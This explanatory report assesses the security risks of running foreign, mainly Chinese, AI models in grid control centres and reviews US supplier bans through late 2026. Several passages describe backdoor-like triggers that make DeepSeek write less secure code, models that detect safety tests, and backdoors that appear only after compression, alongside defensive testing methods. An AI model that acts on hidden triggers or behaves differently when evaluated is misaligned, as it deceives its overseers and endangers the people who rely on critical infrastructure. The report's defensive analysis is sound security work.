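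CAISI's tests are useful to an assessor because it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, much as the invented centre does. CAISI cautions that testing the same models through the developers' online services could give different results.

Much of the recent work measures how well models can hack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) examined a model from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI. According to CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with about 21 percent for GLM-5.2. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, and NIST has since assessed it. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST identified Z.ai's latest model as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

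These scores matter to a critical facility, but they have little to do with whether it should run the model itself. The House committee describes break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 by an attacker whose tool reportedly used a DeepSeek model. A bank would have been just as exposed to the attack if it had banned DeepSeek from its own computers.

Political bias is well documented. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This would be a serious fault in a tool that summarises foreign news for a ministry, but it should matter much less in one that sorts transformer alarms.

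In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek was more likely to write flawed code when the prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers politically sensitive. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of answers with severe security flaws rose from about 19 percent to 27 percent. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes the study.

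CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to produce less secure output in response to a particular phrase. It suggested that this behavior, which resembles a backdoor, could be a side effect of training the model to follow the Party line. The modest size of the effect fits that explanation better than sabotage, because a saboteur would want the trigger to work nearly every time. Whatever the cause, a facility in a place that Beijing considers sensitive should test for it.

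There seems to be no public evidence that a major Chinese developer has deliberately planted a backdoor in a released model. The House committee's investigation has a classified annex, so officials may know more. The lack of public evidence is also less reassuring because evaluators do not have good ways to look for backdoors. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers general ability, hacking, hijacking and safeguards, but does not test for hidden triggers.

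Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some models can detect when they are being evaluated. Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers have seen it in American models too, so it isn't a sign of sabotage.

| | Evidence in Chinese models | Who could exploit it |
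|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weakness | Strong for DeepSeek in 2025, mixed for GLM-5.2 | Any attacker who can get text into the model |
| Political bias | Strong for DeepSeek | Mainly Beijing, through users who trust the answers |
| Deliberate sabotage | None in public | Whoever knows the trigger |

The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the spread of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage and carries security flaws into other countries' systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". That is a fair reason to care about weakness and bias, but it doesn't make sabotage more likely. A developer that hid a trigger in a public model would have to guess which facilities would adopt it and hope that the trigger survived each facility's own training. Swapping the model file on one chosen server looks easier, and an attacker could do that just as well with an American model.

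### Checking the control centre's model

A sensible first step with the invented centre's Chinese model is to check its provenance, because an unofficial copy could come from almost anyone. The assessor downloads the model from the developer's own account and compares its hash with the one the developer publishes. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026.

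Because the centre has trained its copy further, it should compute a new hash when that training ends, store it on a separate machine and check the live file against it every night. This would reveal a swap through the maintenance link, but not anything that was already in the model when the centre downloaded it.

Opening a model file can be dangerous in itself. Many developers have used a format called pickle, which can run code as the file loads. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others using the same weakness were still being found a year later. Because these were conventional malware attacks, they are the best-documented danger in downloaded models.

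The centre can largely avoid this by accepting only formats that store numbers and no code, such as safetensors. If a model is available only as a pickle file, staff can convert it on an isolated machine. They should also refuse old file versions. Smith and Ingram found that Keras, a popular AI library, still runs unsafe code from files made with older versions, despite its safe mode for loading models.

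Behavioural tests should use the centre's own data and the exact version of the model that will run in the control room. Operators often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely. Researchers have built models whose malicious behaviour appears only after compression, so a test of the uncompressed model would miss it.

Replaying old alarms is a good start. If the tool handles 3,000 randomly chosen past alarms without a serious mistake, the centre can be about 95 percent confident that its rate of serious mistakes on similar alarms is below 0.1 percent. This test is useful for finding ordinary weaknesses, but it gives almost no evidence about how the tool would handle an alarm with a trigger that the old records don't contain.

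The testers can do better by changing details that should not matter. For example, replacing a substation's name with that of an equally important one should not change an alarm's priority. Testing 300 substations with 40 typical demand patterns each would mean 12,000 combinations, which would take a little over three hours at one per second. This test would probably expose the sabotage imagined earlier, in which one substation's alarms drop to the bottom of the list on cold winter evenings. It would miss a trigger made from an odd phrase in a maintenance note, so the testers should also add hostile notes of their own and a few politically sensitive place names.

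Comparing the model's output with that of a second model from another developer can reveal errors that the tests missed. Suppose each model assigns the wrong priority to 20 of the 1,000 alarms in a month, with no overlap. They will disagree on 40 alarms, or a little more than one a day, which an engineer can review. If sabotage causes one model to misjudge an alarm, the error would barely change a monthly accuracy figure, but it would appear among these disagreements. If the comparison runs live, the display can use the higher of the two priorities.

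The two models may be less independent than they seem. In a joint September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others of training their models on vast numbers of answers from American ones. A Chinese model and an American one could therefore share some mistakes, and both could have been trained on the same poisoned web pages. A simple program with fixed rules, written by the centre's own engineers, gives a cruder but more independent comparison.

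The most dependable protection is to limit what the model's output can trigger, because this works even if every test missed the backdoor. The invented tool should have no way to operate a breaker. The software around it should accept only an alarm number and a priority from a fixed list, so the model can't pass on a command or a link. The model should choose its suggested next steps from the centre's approved procedures.

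The centre must also decide how far the tool may demote an alarm. If it can only raise priorities, it can't bury an alarm, but it does little to shorten the list on a busy night. A reasonable compromise is to have fixed rules sort alarms into broad classes and the model set the order within each class. The sabotaged model could then push the substation's alarm that winter evening only to the bottom of the critical class. If the class held six alarms, the operators would still have it on their screen.

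## Limiting connections to public networks and outside suppliers

To use a backdoor, most attackers need a way into the system, a way to send it commands and, if they are spying, a way to get data out. Network connections often provide all three, so a facility that removes or restricts its connections can make many flaws unusable, including ones its inspectors never found.

How much limiting connections helps depends on the harm. It helps against spying, because a program that has copied the hypothetical control centre's network diagrams achieves nothing until the copies leave the building. It helps less against sabotage, which does not require sending data out or, in some cases, sending commands in, as with the winter-evening trigger imagined earlier. If the danger is that a supplier cuts off its service, the connection is itself the weak point, because the supplier can stop responding.

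### The links an AI system tends to have

| Link | What it normally carries | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud inference | Questions to a model on the provider's servers, and its answers | Read the questions, change the answers or close the account |
| Telemetry | Usage and error reports to the vendor | Hide stolen data among the reports |
| Licence checks | A regular request for permission to run | Refuse permission |
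| Updates | New software, firmware and models | Deliver malicious code |
| Remote maintenance | Commands from the vendor's staff | Do anything that the staff's account allows |
| Live data feeds | Grid readings, weather forecasts, prices | Supply false data or a hidden trigger |

A conventional alarm program can run on the same rules for years, but an AI tool usually needs recent data and occasional retraining to stay accurate. Its owner therefore has more reasons to keep outside connections open.

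### The 2026 attacks on American water utilities

In July 2026, hackers disrupted American water utilities by attacking programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The attacks involved no known backdoor. CISA (2026) warned on 30 July that attackers were changing passwords to lock operators out and changing the controllers' network addresses to disconnect them. Some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water, and some had to run equipment by hand for long periods.

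In August, CISA said it had seen malicious activity in July against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems, commonly through controllers "connected directly to a cellular modem", as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. CISA did not say how many of the attacks succeeded. The widely repeated figure of at least 12 affected states comes from unnamed sources in ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026), which reported no widespread disruption to water supplies.

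CISA warned that operators, vendors or contractors had installed some of the modems without documenting them. These modems send their traffic over the mobile network and not through the facility's firewall, so an assessor who relies on network logs will not see them. To find them, the assessor would have to walk round the site and check which SIM cards the facility and its contractors pay for.

It is less certain who carried out the July attacks. In CISA's *Government Partners Update Warning of Iran-Affiliated Threat Actors*, US agencies blame hackers affiliated with Iran for a wider campaign against industrial controllers, which they first warned about in April. But *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran without giving direct evidence that it was behind the attacks in Minnesota.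 In late August, *White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns* (Greig, 2026) reported that officials had not blamed any country for the water attacks, though several experts suspected Iran.

Besides locking people out, the attackers in the wider campaign rewrote a controller's program at one American victim to disable its safety shutdown and alarms, according to the security company IOActive (2026). An AI tool that sorts alarms would not help in such a case, because it would receive no alarms.

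The controllers' country of origin seems to have mattered little. Security Affairs' *CISA Urges Utilities to Remove Internet-Exposed PLCs After Minnesota Attacks* reports that the campaign began with products from Rockwell Automation, an American company, and spread to those of France's Schneider Electric and Germany's Siemens. The attackers used ordinary functions available to anyone who can connect and log in. CISA's advice to turn on password protection and change default passwords suggests that logging in was sometimes easy. Exposure to the internet was therefore the main problem, though controllers with stronger login checks would have been better protected.

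Hackers have chosen victims by where their equipment was made. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, including one at a Pennsylvania water utility, and left a message declaring Israeli-made equipment a legitimate target. They probably got in because the controllers had poor password security and were exposed to the internet, according to CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023). Buying a controller from another country might have made the utility a less attractive target, but taking the controller off the internet would have protected it from other attackers too.

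### Filtered links

The least strict design keeps a two-way connection and controls who can use it. A firewall allows traffic only between approved addresses. Outside staff connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel, and often have to work through an intermediate computer that records what they do. CISA recommends that water utilities use a VPN or gateway and a list of approved addresses.

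Limiting connections to public networks keeps out attackers who scan the internet for open controllers. It disrupts an AI system very little, because the system can still receive updates and fresh data and be monitored from outside.

Firewalls and VPN devices have to face the internet, and attackers can break into them. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. Poland's national cyber response team, CERT Polska, found that they had entered through combined firewall and VPN devices that accepted logins without a second proof of identity. The attackers damaged control equipment and cut the farms' communications with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating electricity.

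A filter is also poor at detecting misuse of an approved connection. A compromised program that hid one kilobyte of stolen data a minute in the hypothetical tool's telemetry could send out a five-megabyte network diagram in about three and a half days.

### Private cloud regions

A facility without enough accelerators can rent them in a private cloud region, a set of data centres that a cloud company reserves for a government or other approved customers. Such a region usually keeps the data in the country and reduces the risk from other customers on the same machines. The provider also installs patches, possibly faster than a small utility would.

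The main drawbacks are the price and a smaller choice of models, since new ones tend to reach such regions later. The facility still depends on a network link and the provider's administrators, and a foreign provider still answers to its home government.

Foreign access can persist in such a region. In 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands for them, but often lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report. There is no public evidence that any of the engineers abused the arrangement, but the arrangement resembles the night-time maintenance of the invented centre's tool.

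### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, lets data move in only one direction. A typical model has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other. A hacker who takes over the software at either end still cannot send data backwards, because the hardware for it is missing.

The best direction for a one-way gateway depends on whether the facility is more concerned about sabotage or leaked data. An outward gateway lets a control system send readings to an outside AI tool or security team but blocks commands from coming back through it. This protects against sabotage from outside, but data can still leak. An inward gateway lets in weather data and updates and prevents leaks by the same route, but a malicious update can still get in.

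Cloud inference, remote maintenance and online licence checks cannot work over a single one-way gateway, because they need data to travel in both directions. Even simple file transfers need special software, because the sender receives no confirmation that a file arrived intact. A gateway that only sends data out does allow outside monitoring, which is a considerable advantage over full isolation.

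A one-way gateway protects only the connection it is installed on. An undocumented modem like those CISA warned about would bypass it. Two gateways pointing in opposite directions can also recreate a two-way link if an attacker controls the computers at both ends.

### Air gaps and Stuxnet

An air gap stops remote intruders, live commands and immediate theft of data over the network.

Isolating an AI system from outside networks makes it harder to maintain and monitor. Staff have to carry in every update. If they do so once a month, a security fix released at a random time waits about 15 days on average, not counting testing. No one outside the facility can watch for signs of an intrusion. The model may also become outdated. Suppose a data centre that draws 200 megawatts opens in a region with a peak demand of 4,000 megawatts. A model trained before the centre opened could forecast demand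 about 5 percent too low. The facility running the model could retrain it on its own readings without an outside connection, but it would need staff who know how.

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in June 2010, is the best-known example of an attack that crossed an air gap. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where Siemens controllers managed part of the process. The control network was apparently isolated from the internet. The attackers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, seem to have infected Iranian contractors' computers first and relied on someone to carry the program inside on a USB stick or laptop. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

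Stuxnet exploited a previously unknown flaw in Windows that let it run as soon as someone viewed the contents of an infected USB stick. Parts of it carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese technology companies. It could work inside an isolated network without outside instructions. It acted only on controllers connected to a particular arrangement of motor drives, changing the speed of the centrifuges while hiding the change from the operators. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz.

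The air gap made the attack much harder. The attackers needed several previously unknown flaws, detailed knowledge of the plant and a way to reach people who entered it. Few groups other than states could have managed that. The case is also weak support for a simple rule against foreign equipment. Siemens, a German company, made the controllers, but there is no good evidence that it planted anything in them, and the attackers also exploited Windows and the contractors.

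Stuxnet worked without sending data out, but other malware has stolen files across air gaps. In 2024 the security company ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had targeted isolated computers at a European government organisation. The group's malware copied files onto a USB stick and sent them to the attackers when someone plugged the stick into an internet-connected machine. AI systems create many opportunities for this because staff must keep carrying in large model files and software packages.

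### Official guidance on AI in industrial control systems

In their principles on AI in operational technology, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners favour limited connections over open access or a universal air gap. They advise operators to push the data an AI system needs out of the control network instead of giving the system lasting access to that network. They also want plants to be able to bypass or switch off the AI if it fails.

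For general guidance on connections, CISA refers water utilities to *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology* by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC advises operators to start connections from inside the plant, so that no entry point is left open to outsiders, and to prepare a plan for isolating the plant in an emergency.

A joint US advisory published by IC3 (2026), the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, recommends a simpler measure for operators of Rockwell controllers, which is to turn the physical mode switch to "run". On many models, this prevents remote changes to the program, and an attacker cannot turn the switch back remotely.

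All of this is advice, and the operator still chooses the design. That seems reasonable, because a tool that only forecasts demand can tolerate more delay and isolation than one that helps balance the grid every few seconds.

### What the December 2026 cryptography warning could mean

VPNs, remote sessions and signed updates depend on cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers found them while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a programming error would not remove them.

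The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Post-quantum cryptography uses mathematical problems that experts expect to be hard even for a quantum computer.

The US government had said on 2 December that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A day later, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that a new and valid discovery affected algorithms in current use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse also saw no immediate threat and expected the problem to remain "the domain of national security", with criminals unable to exploit it. His assessment is less reassuring for a critical facility than for a bank customer,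 because the facility's most dangerous enemies are states.

The consequences for a facility depend on which algorithms are weak, and neither the companies nor the agencies have said which ones are. If the weaknesses affect the methods that keep a connection's contents secret, an attacker who recorded the invented centre's maintenance sessions could eventually read them. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Upgrading the encryption would not protect data already recorded, such as network diagrams that the vendor had copied over the link.

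A weakness in a digital signature method might let an attacker forge an update or pose as the vendor. The NSA has told operators of national security systems to find and remove several unapproved cryptographic methods, including some widely used to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the agency does not say anyone has broken these methods.

Firmware is the hardest part to fix because a device often checks firmware signatures with an algorithm and key that its maker built into the hardware. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that these may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", so some devices may need replacing. Until then, limiting connections would help, because an attacker with a forged update still has to deliver it. The centre can also compare each firmware file's hash with one that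 the vendor supplies by a separate route.

The agencies mainly advise listing where a system uses cryptography and moving to post-quantum methods faster. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). For US agencies more broadly, the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) sets the goal of removing as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. Britain has the same date for its highest-priority systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap for equipment that cannot change yet.

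There is some doubt about the replacements too. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research on lattice mathematics, which underlies two of the new standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in its standards. For signing firmware, the NSA also approves LMS and XMSS, two methods that do not depend on lattices. When the invented centre buys replacement cards, it should ask for post-quantum firmware signatures and, if the hardware allows it, a way to change the algorithm later.

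### Redrawing the control centre's connections

Suppose the hypothetical centre's AI server has a two-way connection to the grid control system, downloads weather forecasts from the internet, and sends usage data to the vendor. The vendor and its foreign subcontractor can log in at any hour. Because the AI tool only advises operators, the centre can give up much of this convenience.

| Link | New arrangement | What the centre gives up |
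|---|---|---|
| Grid readings | One-way gateway from the control system to the AI server | Showing the tool's advice on the control system's own screens |
| Weather forecasts | One-way gateway inwards that accepts only numbers within a plausible range | Written weather warnings |
| Updates | Staff carry in checked files monthly, and urgent fixes within two days | Same-day updates |
| Maintenance | The vendor works on a duplicate server elsewhere, with invented data | Remote repairs |
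| Telemetry and licence checks | None, under a licence that works offline | Some vendor support |
| Security logs | One-way gateway outwards to the centre's own security team, with fixed event codes only | Detailed outside analysis |

The AI server now has a separate screen in the control room and cannot send anything to the control system. The vendor can still diagnose most faults on the duplicate server, and its corrections go through the same checks as any other update before they reach the real one. The subcontractor abroad no longer has access to the live system.

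The weather and log gateways carry data in opposite directions, so an attacker who controlled both outside ends and had already compromised the server could use them as a slow two-way link. Fixed formats and a limit on the size of each file leave little room for hidden messages. These measures would not stop the winter-evening trigger, so the centre still needs its fixed alarm classes.

If the tool fails at 2 a.m., nobody can log in remotely to repair it. The operators switch it off and work from the ordinary alarm display until an engineer arrives in the morning. Before disconnecting the maintenance link, the centre should rehearse this on a night with enough alarms to make the exercise realistic.

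## Applying United States bans on named suppliers and equipment

A facility can test a supplier's products and cut their connections, but it rarely learns what an intelligence agency knows about the supplier. A government can act on that knowledge and ban the supplier, and the United States has several laws for doing so. Some let officials name a company and bar everything it sells. Others cover a type of equipment, such as grid controls, from any company tied to certain countries.

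### How the 2018 Act works

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is the main law for keeping a named supplier out of federal systems. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law to the ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company whose products the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to remove in 2017. The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, made up of officials from purchasing, security and intelligence agencies.

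A case starts with a referral, which can come from inside or outside the federal government, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. The council then studies public and non-public information about the supplier and may recommend a ban.

The council must tell the supplier about the recommendation and the criteria behind it, and the supplier has 30 days to respond. The notice can omit facts whose disclosure would harm national security, so the supplier may have to respond without knowing the full basis for the recommendation.

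The recommendation then goes to three officials. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Each decides separately, so one part of the government may ban a product that another part keeps using.

An exclusion order bars agencies from buying the supplier's products and can bar contractors from using them in government work. A removal order requires agencies to remove products they have already installed, including on systems that contractors run for them. An agency that cannot comply may ask the issuing official for an exception. The official must review each order at least once a year. The supplier has 60 days to challenge an order in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

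Contractors must check a government website, SAM.gov, for new orders at least every three months. If they find one, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they have supplied or used the banned product, and report it if they have. The standard contract clause defines a reasonable inquiry as a search of information the company already holds, and does not require an audit. A contractor can therefore comply and still miss a banned component that its supplier never declared.

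### The Acronis order

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced the first public order under the Act in September 2025, almost seven years after Congress passed it. The order bans Acronis AG, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, and its affiliates. Intelligence agencies may not buy Acronis products and must remove those they have. The ban also covers contracts that involve "sensitive compartmented information", a category of closely held intelligence.

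The order has no end date. It took effect on 11 July 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), but did not appear on SAM.gov until 15 September. A contractor who checked the site as instructed during those 66 days would not have found the order.

The public entry gives no reasons for the order. Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces its wording, which refers to a notice sent to Acronis and to further information on a classified network. Secrecy may protect the government's sources, but it makes the order hard for anyone else to use. A power company that runs Acronis software knows that officials with access to intelligence saw a risk, but not whether they were worried about Acronis's owners, its code or one of its employees. It therefore cannot tell whether blocking the software's internet access would be enough.

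The order soon applied beyond the intelligence agencies. On 18 September the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, told suppliers on its main contract lists that the order would apply to them too. According to the National Law Review, contractors were also unsure what counted as prohibited "use". For example, it was unclear whether the order covered a firm that ran Acronis only to back up its own payroll while doing unrelated work for an agency.

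### The DeepSeek order

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin used the same Act against the Chinese company DeepSeek in Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. The order has a release date of 24 July 2026, but the Federal Register published it only on 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the notice.

The order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products immediately or seek an exception. It also covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". It does not cover the agencies' national security systems, which have separate rules. Private companies and individuals may keep using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The order therefore applies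 to the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, but not to a privately owned utility that runs a DeepSeek model in its control room.

Unlike the Acronis entry, the DeepSeek order gives reasons. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence bodies broad access to private companies' infrastructure. Its service collects personal information when users open an account, and it may track them. Officials' questions could reveal useful information about American people or programmes. The order also cites outside research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

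Most of these reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and online service. Only the warning about the models applies to a downloaded copy on an isolated government server, and nobody has publicly shown a planted backdoor in a DeepSeek model. The evidence therefore supports removing the service much more strongly than removing every copy of the weights.

A complete ban still has the practical advantage that officials can more easily check whether an office uses DeepSeek than whether hundreds of offices have each isolated it properly. The order gives agencies 60 days from the date it is issued to apply in writing for exceptions. An agency must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and describe any other protection it could use. CISA then approves or rejects the request.

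Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not specify how to count the 60 days. If they ran from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. If they ran from publication, it ends on 19 December. Agencies may have received the order directly in July, but a vendor that learned of it in October could have been too late to help its customers apply.

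Until removal is complete, the order encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic, add logging and controls against data theft, and flag unusual activity. China's foreign ministry responded that the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far and politicising trade.

### Finding DeepSeek inside other products

The words "developed using DeepSeek implementations" almost certainly cover a product that contains a DeepSeek model. On a broad reading, they could also cover a program whose developers asked DeepSeek for help with the code. An agency that wants to be safe must therefore consider several kinds of dependence, some of which leave far fewer traces than others.

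| How a product may depend on DeepSeek | How an agency could find out |
|---|---|
| It sends questions to DeepSeek's online service | Network logs, unless the vendor forwards the questions from its own servers |
| It contains an unaltered DeepSeek model | Comparing the file's hash with the published one |
| It contains a DeepSeek model that the vendor has trained further | The lineage field of the AI-BOM, or a close comparison of the parameters |
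| It contains another model trained on DeepSeek's answers | The developer's records, or its word |
| Its programmers used DeepSeek to write code | The vendor's records, if it kept any |

A model's name is a poor guide to who made it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several small models made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own R1 model. A vendor could truthfully describe one of the Llama-based models as a version of Llama. If the vendor used the model through a cloud service, the agency would never have the file and could not compute its hash to identify it.

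Suppose an agency uses 300 software products and asks the vendor of each whether DeepSeek had any part in it. The vendors say no for 240 products, say yes for 10 and do not answer for 50. The agency can remove the 10. It might then request an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) for the 50 products with no answer and for any of the 240 that contain a language model. It would probably never know which programmers used DeepSeek to write a few lines of code. That seems tolerable, because reviewers can inspect the code whatever tool produced it.

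Because this order names only one company, it also does not stop an agency from replacing DeepSeek with a model from another Chinese developer, even though the reasoning about Chinese law would apply to that developer as well.

### Executive Order 14420 on grid equipment

On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the power stations and high-voltage lines that serve whole regions. The White House's version of *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* has the order number 14420, but the Federal Register's copy (2026), filed for publication, has 14421.

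The order prohibits buying, importing, transferring or installing equipment only if the Energy Secretary has determined that the transaction meets both parts of a test. Some headlines overstated this as a ban on foreign-made equipment.

The first part requires that a "Covered Foreign Entity", or a party it owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, designed, developed, made or supplied the equipment or something critical to it. That can be a component, software, firmware, a digital or maintenance service, or remote access. The second part requires that the transaction pose an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorised access or supply disruption, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on infrastructure or the economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

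The order applies this test only to "foreign-produced" equipment, which it defines as "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States". A Covered Foreign Entity is a country under a US arms embargo or sanctions regime listed in the arms-export rules, or a person tied to its government by ownership, control or jurisdiction. China, Russia and Iran are on that list. The Secretary can add others whose conduct harms American security or foreign policy. Four invented purchases show how the definitions interact.

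| Purchase by a US utility | Foreign-produced? | Tied to a Covered Foreign Entity? | Can the Secretary block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean transformer with no Chinese parts | Yes | No | No, unless the Secretary adds the supplier |
| Chinese inverter | Yes | Yes | Yes, after finding a serious enough risk |
| German relay with critical firmware from a Chinese company | Yes | Yes, through the firmware | Yes, after finding a serious enough risk |
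| Battery system assembled in Texas by a Chinese-owned company | Apparently not | Yes | Apparently not |

The order handles the German relay well, because a rule that looked only at the label would have missed the firmware. It seems to leave a gap for the Texan battery. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover a product whose final assembly takes place in the United States, even if a Chinese company designed it and can update it remotely. The Energy Department may try to close this gap when it writes its rules.

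The order also reaches equipment that utilities bought before 26 August. After making the necessary determinations, the Secretary can require owners to identify, isolate, monitor, secure, disconnect, replace or remove it. The Secretary must first consider reliability and safety, whether secure replacements are available, and whether essential service would continue. The requirements may also be phased in. This is sensible because removing a working transformer without a spare could cause the kind of blackout the order is meant to prevent.

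Suppliers can seek approval in advance. The Secretary may publish a list of pre-qualified equipment and vendors, and sales from that list would be exempt from the prohibition. Listing would give a buyer some certainty, although the Secretary can still restrict a listed supplier later. Suppliers can also negotiate safeguards, such as removing a maker's remote access, as a condition of approval for a sale that the order would otherwise prohibit.

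Rules to implement the order are due within 120 days, by 24 December 2026, and the deadline had not passed as of 5 December. The order calls for rules only "as needed". They could name countries and companies, identify equipment for closer scrutiny, and set up licences. Buyers should check for new rules before signing, because a later determination could apply to a purchase that began after 26 August.

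Trump had signed a similar order in May 2020, and that December the Energy Department barred some utilities that supply important military sites from buying certain Chinese equipment. The Biden administration suspended the ban days after it took effect and revoked it in April 2021. A utility that had rushed to change its purchasing would have gained little from the rule itself.

The new order might do little about AI tools. Its list includes inverters, relays, batteries and industrial control systems, but no general-purpose servers or accelerators. The order also excludes items with broader uses unrelated to its security concerns. If the invented control centre were in the United States, the order would probably not cover its Chinese-assembled server board and Chinese model as long as the tool only advised operators. The order could more easily cover software built into a relay or control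 system, because officials may consider associated software, firmware and remote access.

### Other bans on equipment and models

Bot Mutiny reports that Congress passed a law in December 2025 targeting the use of DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, which DHS's later order does not cover. The provision came with the annual defence act for 2026 and is in force.

Starting in December 2027, a 2022 law will forbid agencies to buy products or services containing semiconductors traceable to SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, or certain other Chinese companies. In February 2026, the government proposed purchasing rules to implement the ban, according to Inside Government Contracts. Vendors will have to trace chips that may not appear on any parts list, such as the power controllers on a server board.

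In July 2026 the government also limited foreign robots and inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. It plans to ban Chinese data-centre devices too. That ban could matter more to the owner of an AI server than the grid order does, depending on which devices it covers.

### Anthropic: an American company as a supply-chain risk

In 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic, an American AI developer, a "supply-chain risk". US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and it held a top-secret facility clearance. Its terms for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions.

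On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. The department formally designated the company on 3 March under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

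The government's main argument was about trust in a system that nobody can fully inspect. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought its limits had been crossed. He called the model a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that Anthropic had sought an approval role in operations, attacked the department in the press, and questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. In court, the government stopped relying on the claim about remote interference and argued instead that Anthropic could "poison" a future version of the model.

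Anthropic replied that it had no technical means to do what the memo described. Once the department installs a model, the company cannot see the questions, change the model or shut it down. A new version takes effect only after the department and its cloud providers have tested and approved it. Anthropic said it did not consider Claude reliable enough for the two prohibited uses, and it had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

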